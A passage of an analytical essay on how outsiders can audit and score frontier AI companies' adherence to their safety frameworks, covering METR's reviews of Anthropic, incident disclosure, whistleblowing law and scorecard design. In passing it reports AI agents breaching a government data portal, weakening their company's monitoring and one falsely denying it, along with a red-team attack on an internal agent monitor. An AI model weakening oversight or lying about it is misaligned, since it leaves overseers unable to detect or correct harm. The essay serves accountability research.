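Their own examples from other industries are reasons for caution. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts. Auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients have a reason to be lenient, and frontier AI has only a handful of clients. The proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and creating a non-profit body that would work to government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the contributors work for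 organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing.

Better access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more. Under the proposal, boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version.

### Following the rules and judging the risk

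Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower review in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The reviewer would assess only whether a company was complying with its framework. They compare minimal to comprehensive options for who should do the review, what evidence the reviewer should see and how much to publish. They also acknowledge that a review costs money, could leak secrets and could damage the company's reputation.

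In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would not assess whether the outcomes were good.

Suppose a framework requires a company to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that is too dangerous. A compliance reviewer would check the date of the test, who signed the decision and whether the company released the same model it had tested. Someone reviewing the risk judgement would ask whether the test could detect the danger and whether "low risk" was a reasonable reading of the results. A company that skipped a required test on a harmless model would fail the compliance review even though it was right about the risk.

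Compliance reviewers can rely on dates, signatures and logs, but risk reviewers have much less to work with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" has got ahead of the science. This worry also applies to compliance reviews when a rule requires the company to judge a risk acceptable, because the reviewer may be able to confirm only that the company made the judgement.

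### METR's first review of a Risk Report

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is mostly of the second kind. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using some non-public material and published its findings on 8 May.

METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It had found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long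 before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own later tests of the model supported that conclusion, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. Based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed, which a review that recorded only "agrees" or "disagrees" would not have shown.

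Anthropic planned to revise the report after seeing the criticism. METR published one review of the original report and another of the expected revision. It recommended the review of the original to readers because it described the report as METR had received it. If readers saw only a review of the revised report, a company could correct its mistakes during the review and appear never to have made them.

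### Deeper access and more redactions

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in mid-August. It runs to 186 pages, and METR reviewed two parts of it under very different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. This is reassuring about the published review, but if Anthropic had ever vetoed a review, the public might not know that it existed.

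METR's team had far more material for the part on automated research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the material included measurements from training, computing use, forecasts for a future model and test scores for unreleased models.

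*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. The length of the work and the interviews would fit AAL-2 on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, but that level also requires direct access to the systems.

METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup had been 1.3 times or three times.

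The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from something like more computing power.

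In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The version METR saw was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

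METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

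The August judgement may still have been right, because three more months of progress came before that announcement. But the announcement shows how the two kinds of review can overlap. Anthropic kept its promise to publish a Risk Report, and a compliance reviewer could have marked that commitment as met. Yet a company that wrongly places itself just below a threshold may neglect the duties that apply above it while following every procedure it believes applies.

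Outsiders can't settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether their findings depended on them, and they published a table showing which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Even the unredacted evidence would not have settled the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

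Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The concern is serious, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk under review. But Anthropic also had the most to lose from the evidence, and it decided which parts were too dangerous to publish. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let someone other than Anthropic or its chosen reviewer judge the redactions without making the details public.

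### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic formalised the arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the six employees received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

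METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is good evidence of its independence so far, but its next assessment depends on access that Anthropic can end. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an external review of the August report on its own authority. It had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

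Outside review is also slow. On 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic published its August report, METR published its criticism of the report's section on automated research. By then Anthropic had issued the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 came out four days later. Observers should apply METR's findings to the models and dates that METR examined, not to the company in general.

Some of METR's work comes closer to testing practice directly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. A reviewer who tries to defeat a safeguard learns both whether it exists and whether it works. GAO also tried to defeat safeguards, but from outside, and no covert tester could have reached Anthropic's system without the company's help.

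### When companies report their own failures

Incident reports show what a company's practice was when something went wrong. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI's staff had the logs, so they could describe actions that no outsider saw, but they also chose which cases to publish and how to describe them. California's attorney general later alleged that OpenAI had told his investigators about many more cases.

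In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it from OpenAI until September. The delay was at least 63 days. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

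In such a case, an observer should record when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the people affected. A long gap before discovery means the company's monitoring was poor, while a long gap afterwards means someone delayed or decided not to tell. The 63 days cover both gaps, so they can't show by themselves whether monitoring or disclosure went wrong at OpenAI.

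The new AI laws set deadlines that are much shorter:

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office |
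| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

These deadlines might not have helped Australia. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Reports also go to public authorities in California, New York or Europe, not to the organisation whose system an agent has entered, although ordinary data-breach laws may require a separate notice. Starting in 2027, California will publish only anonymous, combined figures from the reports it receives, so the public may learn that incidents are rising but not at which company.

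Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be worse than not comparing them at all. Suppose one company has 40 incidents, notices 30 of them and publishes all 30. Another has 100, notices 20 and publishes five. The first company looks six times as dangerous, although it had fewer than half as many incidents, monitored its systems better and hid nothing it found. If customers and journalists punish it for publishing 30 incidents, it will start to publish fewer.

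ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed in its August report an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen requests and answers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. If its policy required that filter throughout, a strict coder would have to record a breach, even though nobody outside the company could have found it. The coder should also record on a separate line that Anthropic reported the gap voluntarily, so that the disclosure is visible but doesn't cancel the breach.

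Companies can report only the incidents they detect, so a model that disables monitoring can also reduce the number of incidents recorded. OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so.

Independent investigators could check a company's account of an incident. In July, METR set out which questions they should answer, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. It has since published its own brief investigation of how the agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. Aviation has long had permanent public bodies that can investigate incidents without an airline's invitation.

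### What staff can reveal

Employees see things that auditors may not think to ask about, such as a test moved because of a deadline or a meeting where someone overruled the safety team. Whether they report these things depends partly on the law.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, regularly update the person who reported, and share the reports with senior management. An engineer in another role who sees staff skip a test may have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of any statute to the government. Skipping a test can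 now be such a violation, because SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

Neither law gives clear protection to someone who goes to a journalist. The EU's Whistleblower Directive does in some circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. It has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Because it is a directive, workers' protection depends on how well their own country has transposed it. In March 2025 the Court of Justice imposed financial penalties on five member states for transposing it late, including €34 million for Germany.

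Company policies matter as much as statutes because employees read their contracts first. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised not to use such agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded to have published its full whistleblowing policy. When a company doesn't publish its policy, outsiders can't assess it, and staff at rival companies may find it hard to compare it with their own.

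Employees can reveal how a company carried out a safety commitment. OpenAI, for example, had promised the White House that it would test its models before release. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that leaders had fixed GPT-4o's launch date in advance and that staff had to squeeze the safety tests into a single week (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). According to one employee, the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

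OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team confirmed that testing had been compressed and conceded that this was not the best way to do it. That partial confirmation makes the account much stronger than anonymous complaints alone, which may come from people with a grievance or a narrow view of events.

On the public record, the promise to test GPT-4o before release should still be coded "shown kept", because the tests took place and OpenAI published results. The employees revealed that the launch date was fixed, which left little chance that a bad result would change anything. Someone who had read only the system card could have counted the tests, but would have had no reason to ask how many days the testers had.

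## Which EU indicators carry over to AI companies

The European Commission compares member states every year, and anyone who wants to compare AI companies the same way has to decide which of the Commission's indicators to copy. An indicator is worth copying if it applies the same standard to every company, counts something definite, and uses evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Companies should also find it hard to improve their score without improving their conduct, and there should be enough cases to compare.

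### Eight indicators and five tests

| Indicator | Same standard for all | Definite unit | Independent source | Hard to game | Enough cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication delay | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for system cards |
| Transposition deficit | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Long-overdue documents | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conformity | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
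| Application rate | No | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Partly |
| Number of enforcement cases | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Time to correct | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Repeat breaches | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

No indicator passes every test, but most can still be useful after some changes:

| Indicator | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publication delay | Carries over | Anyone can check a date, and the leading companies release several models a year |
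| Transposition deficit | Does not carry over | One missing document changes the rate too much, and the lateness disappears from it on publication |
| Long-overdue documents | Carries over if changed | The EU's two-year limit is far longer than the time a model stays current |
| Conformity | Carries over if changed | Companies write their own frameworks, so the examiner has to use a text they share and record the version |
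| Application rate | Carries over if changed | It has to be a range, and companies have made different promises |
| Number of enforcement cases | Does not carry over | It depends too much on who noticed a breach and chose to pursue it |
| Time to correct | Carries over if changed | A single case can be informative, but someone outside the company should confirm the correction |
| Repeat breaches | Carries over if changed | There are too few for a rate, so the observer should list each one with the date the company learned of the earlier breach |

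Almost no company would exceed the two-year limit for long-overdue items. The Seoul frameworks were due on 10 February 2025, so none can be two years late before 10 February 2027, even though several signatories had published nothing by December 2025. For a system card, a better limit is the release of the company's next flagship model, because a card still missing then was never available while its model was the newest.

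The application rate has a more serious problem, because each company chooses the promises that go into it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" in cybersecurity, which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking, completing a simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in two. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so Mythos Preview's hacking ability triggered no extra safeguards under that policy.

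OpenAI's application rate therefore includes cybersecurity promises that it could break, while Anthropic's includes none from that policy. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, but a coder couldn't count that as a promise kept. The fairest comparison covers only promises both companies made, such as publishing test results. The observer can then separately list the promises only one company made, so that neither benefits from promising less.

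### Two indicators to add

Because AI companies can rewrite their own frameworks, a scorecard for them should also cover revisions. Revisions are most revealing when a model is close to a threshold. An observer could list every change to the relevant clauses between the day a company first says publicly that a model may reach a threshold and the day the model is released.

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it acknowledged that its next models might need ASL-3 protections. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and activated the protections eight days later, so the change falls inside the window. OpenAI's window for Astra opened on 7 August 2026, when the company said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. Eleven days later it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI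 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

A revision made while a model is near a threshold could make the rules stricter, and OpenAI's rewrite might do so. If a revision weakens them, the observer needs to compare changes inside the window with the same company's changes at other times before attributing the weakening to the threshold. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. If a company changed 12 clauses while a model was near a threshold and weakened nine of them, that would also be 75%, so the threshold may have had nothing to do with it.

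Zhu also checked whether companies disclose what they changed. Eight of the revisions came with a changelog or an announcement. For 64% of the material changes in those eight, the company did not say there which specific commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment counts as disclosure. By the stricter test, companies failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones.

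Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Its announcement failed the stricter test for 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

These percentages are approximate. Claude models helped code the changes and carried out all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded them independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, but the overall results changed by only a few points.

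The second addition is the share of triggered commitments that outsiders can't observe, which equals the width of the compliance range. The EU needs this indicator less because the people a directive protects can often see whether anyone applies it, as doctors can when a directive limits their working hours. ChatGPT users can't see how OpenAI tested the model.

A company can reduce this share by publishing more, which would usually be an improvement. Some commitments, such as those on protecting model weights, have details that need to stay private. An observer should list these separately, since an auditor could check them and publish only the result.

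### How the Commission adds up its colours

To get each state's transposition card, the European Commission added six colour scores with these cut-offs in December 2025:

| Indicator | Green (+1) | Yellow (0) | Red (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposition deficit | 1% or less | Not used | More than 1% |
| Change in the backlog over a year | Fall | No change | Rise |
| Directives overdue by two years or more | None | Not used | One or more |
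| Average delay | More than 10% below the EU average | Within 10% of it | More than 10% above it |
| Conformity deficit | More than 10% below the EU average | Within 10% of it | More than 10% above it |
| Length of proceedings for late transposition | Up to 12 months | 12 to 18 months | More than 18 months |

Anyone with the data can recompute a state's colour, which is a major strength. However, five of the six indicators measure lateness, and only one measures the content of national law. A state that did well on the five lateness indicators could transpose directives badly and still score 5 − 1 = 4, when a green card requires only two points. This didn't happen in 2025, when every state with a green card had an average or better conformity deficit.

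The Commission scores infringements on a separate card from transposition, using four indicators. In December 2025, Latvia had a red card for transposition but, according to the European Commission, was one of only three states with above-average results on infringements. If the Commission had merged the two cards, Latvia might have appeared to have no particular problem.

Researchers also have reason to keep these measures separate, because readers could otherwise mistake a finding about late transposition for one about practice. In *How robust are compliance findings?*, Angelova, Dannwolf and König (2012) drew up a codebook for comparing studies of EU compliance, with different codes for timely transposition, correct transposition, actual application and infringements, and another for studies that combine such measures.

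### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ranking of AI companies relies on expert judgement instead of fixed cut-offs. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then assigned letter grades in the domains that suited their expertise, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

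| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
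| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

An A is worth 4.0 on this scale, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table but a C+ in one passage of the text. The C is probably correct, because a C+ starts at 2.3 if the Institute rounds down, as it seems to have done for the other companies. Small gaps between scores mean little. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, and a single expert could have reversed their order by changing one grade.

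A company could raise its overall grade on the Index without following its safety framework any better, because the Index was not designed to measure whether companies keep their promises. For safety frameworks, the experts mainly grade the published text. Other domains cover matters such as safety benchmarks, military work and support for outside researchers. Answering the Institute's survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

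The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or differed widely. The Index isn't fully independent of SaferAI's ranking either, because the Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on the same evidence. Similar results in the two rankings would therefore be weaker evidence than similar results from two separate assessments.

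The experts graded against fixed standards, which is one advantage over the Commission's method. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. If they had compared each company only with the average of those four, all four could have stayed yellow while every text got worse.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This may have made the grades harsher overall, but it doesn't easily explain why one company ranked above another.

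Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral publishes the weights of its models and argued that businesses that use them can decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to build in. It also said that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on the power of a few companies.

The objection is fair for at least one indicator. The experts considered whether companies prevent customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning a model, and a developer has little control over this once it has published the weights. But Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish model weights, and both scored higher than Mistral. Mistral can also publish a safety framework or answer a survey while keeping its weights open. A good scorecard would mark the fine-tuning indicator as not applicable to open-weight models and keep the others.

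### How one total hides the gap

The White House study by Wang and colleagues shows how a total score can hide which items a company omitted. IBM and Nvidia each scored 86% on public reporting and OpenAI scored 71%, although OpenAI had reported its safety evaluations and the other two had not. IBM and Nvidia each lost one point out of seven for that omission, the same as for any other item.

The problem is worse when a total combines publication with practice. Take two invented companies:

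| | Publication | Conformity | Application | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100% | 95% | 15% | 70% |
| Company B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Company A publishes everything and has an excellent framework that it mostly ignores, but it ties with Company B. If the index had three indicators for publication, two for conformity and one for application, Company A would score 84% and easily beat Company B. An index tends to drift toward this kind of weighting because documents are much easier to count.

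One remedy is a geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. Company A then falls to 52%, while Company B stays at 70%. That ranking is more sensible, but a reader who sees only the 52% can't tell whether the company is mediocre at everything or very bad at one thing.

A total can also hide uncertainty. If outsiders know only that Company A's application rate is between 15% and 75%, its simple average could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The 60-point range on the most important question becomes a 20-point range in the total, and even the low end of that range looks respectable.

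### A scorecard for an invented company

Larkfield is an invented AI company that signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice. Two coders examined one calendar year and found 20 commitments in its framework that events had triggered. They separated the promises to publish something from the rest:

| Kind of promise | Triggered | Kept | Broken | Not observable | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
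| Disclosure | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Testing | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% to 80% |
| Safeguards | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20% to 60% |
| Decisions about release | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% to 75% |

For all 20 promises together, compliance is between 40% and 80%. Without the six disclosure promises, it is between 14% and 71%. Larkfield's record of publishing documents had lifted the lower limit by 26 points, so the scorecard leaves those six out of application:

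| Measure | What the observer found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Seven documents due | Six on time, one system card three days late |
| Conformity | Ten requirements from the Seoul pledge and the Code: eight met, one not met, one disputed between the coders | 80% to 90% |
| Application | 14 promises on testing, safeguards and release | 14% to 71% |
| Not observable | Eight of those 14 promises | 57% |
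| Revisions near a threshold | Four changes inside the window, six outside | Three of four weakened, against four of six |
| Changes identified | Ten changes, of which Larkfield's changelog identified five | 50% |
| Response to accusations | One accusation, on 12 September | Full answer after 40 days, no correction after 110 days |
| Repeat breaches | None after the accusation | None |

Larkfield is punctual and has a good framework, but it broke at least four, and possibly as many as 12, promises that would have taken time or money to keep. The revisions are inconclusive, because if Larkfield had weakened one fewer clause inside the window, the share weakened there would have been 50% instead of 75%, which is below the share outside it.

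The scorecard has no total. A reader who cares mostly about punctuality can look at the first row, while a regulator who can demand documents would probably start with the eight promises outsiders couldn't check.

### When to suspect a dead letter

An AI company matches the pattern of the EU's dead letters if it publishes promptly and has high conformity, but its upper limit for application stays low for at least two years. The upper limit is more informative than the lower one, because a low lower limit may only mean that the company is secretive. If the upper limit is below 50%, the company has demonstrably broken more than half of its triggered promises.

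Larkfield's upper limit is 71%, so it doesn't fit the pattern yet. If it did, an observer would still need to rule out two innocent explanations.

A company may breach its framework because the framework is new. If it adopts strict rules in January, it may need several months to hire testers and build monitoring systems. Breaches in those months still count if the rules were already in force, but they should become rarer as the staff catch up. The observer should therefore date each breach and check whether the company admitted in advance that some of the work was unfinished. Breaches that continue at the same rate in the second year are much harder to excuse.

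The company and the coders may also interpret a clause differently. Suppose two of Larkfield's four breaches depend on one clause that Larkfield says didn't apply to the model. If Larkfield had published that interpretation before it tested the model, the coders should calculate compliance both with and without those two promises. Without them, 12 promises remain, of which two were kept, two were broken and eight can't be observed, so compliance would be between 17% and 83%. A conclusion that changes this much with one clause is too weak to support an accusation.

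If the upper limit stays low after both checks, the framework probably has little influence on the company's work, though that wouldn't show that anyone planned it that way.

### Once companies know the indicators

A company that knows how outsiders will score it can improve its conduct, its disclosure or only its score. The best evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a ranking that scores AI developers out of 100. For the 2023 edition, researchers collected public information themselves, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58.

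Much of that gain was real, because companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Then the researchers revised the indicators for 2025, and the average score fell to 40. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

The companies may have learned to do well on the old questions without becoming more open in general. But the group of companies had also changed, and Anthropic and Mistral no longer submitted reports. Some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs, still one of the top three, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing only the questions that stayed the same would help separate these causes.

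Companies that made the effort to prepare their own reports also scored considerably higher, according to Wan and colleagues. IBM scored 95, the highest in the ranking's history, although it had only summarised its existing governance practices when it owed a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, a ranking is more likely to improve the lowest scorers than the leaders.

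Companies appear to notice the AI Safety Index as well. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He didn't say whether those discussions had changed any safety practice.

Larkfield could improve its own scorecard in several ways without making its models any safer:

| What Larkfield could do | Effect on its results | Countermeasure |
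|---|---|---|
| Add ten trivial promises and keep them | The lower limit for application rises from 14% to 50% | Score new promises separately in their first year |
| Delete the four promises it broke | The upper limit rises from 71% to 100% | Keep withdrawn promises on the scorecard for another year |
| Call every release a preview | The publication delay disappears | Count from the first use outside the company |
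| Copy the best clauses from its rivals | Conformity rises | Never report conformity without application |
| Weaken clauses before any model comes close | The threshold window stays empty | Log every revision, whatever its timing |
| Bury important edits among trivial ones in a marked-up copy | Every change counts as disclosed | Ask for a list of the promises that changed |

As the last countermeasure, Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change to a commitment and its direction. California requires companies to justify changes, and the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy either requirement with a general statement, such as that it has made its safeguards more flexible. Zhu's list would be harder to write vaguely, and outsiders could check it against the old and new texts.

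Observers also have to decide how often to change their indicators. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two. This makes trends easier to follow, but companies also know in advance what to work on. Wan and colleagues changed theirs more, which made the trend harder to interpret.

A compromise would be to publish a fixed set of indicators and, after the year ends, examine a few randomly chosen commitments from each company much more closely. The yearly figures would stay comparable, and each company would have a reason to keep all its commitments because it couldn't know in advance which ones the observer would examine.
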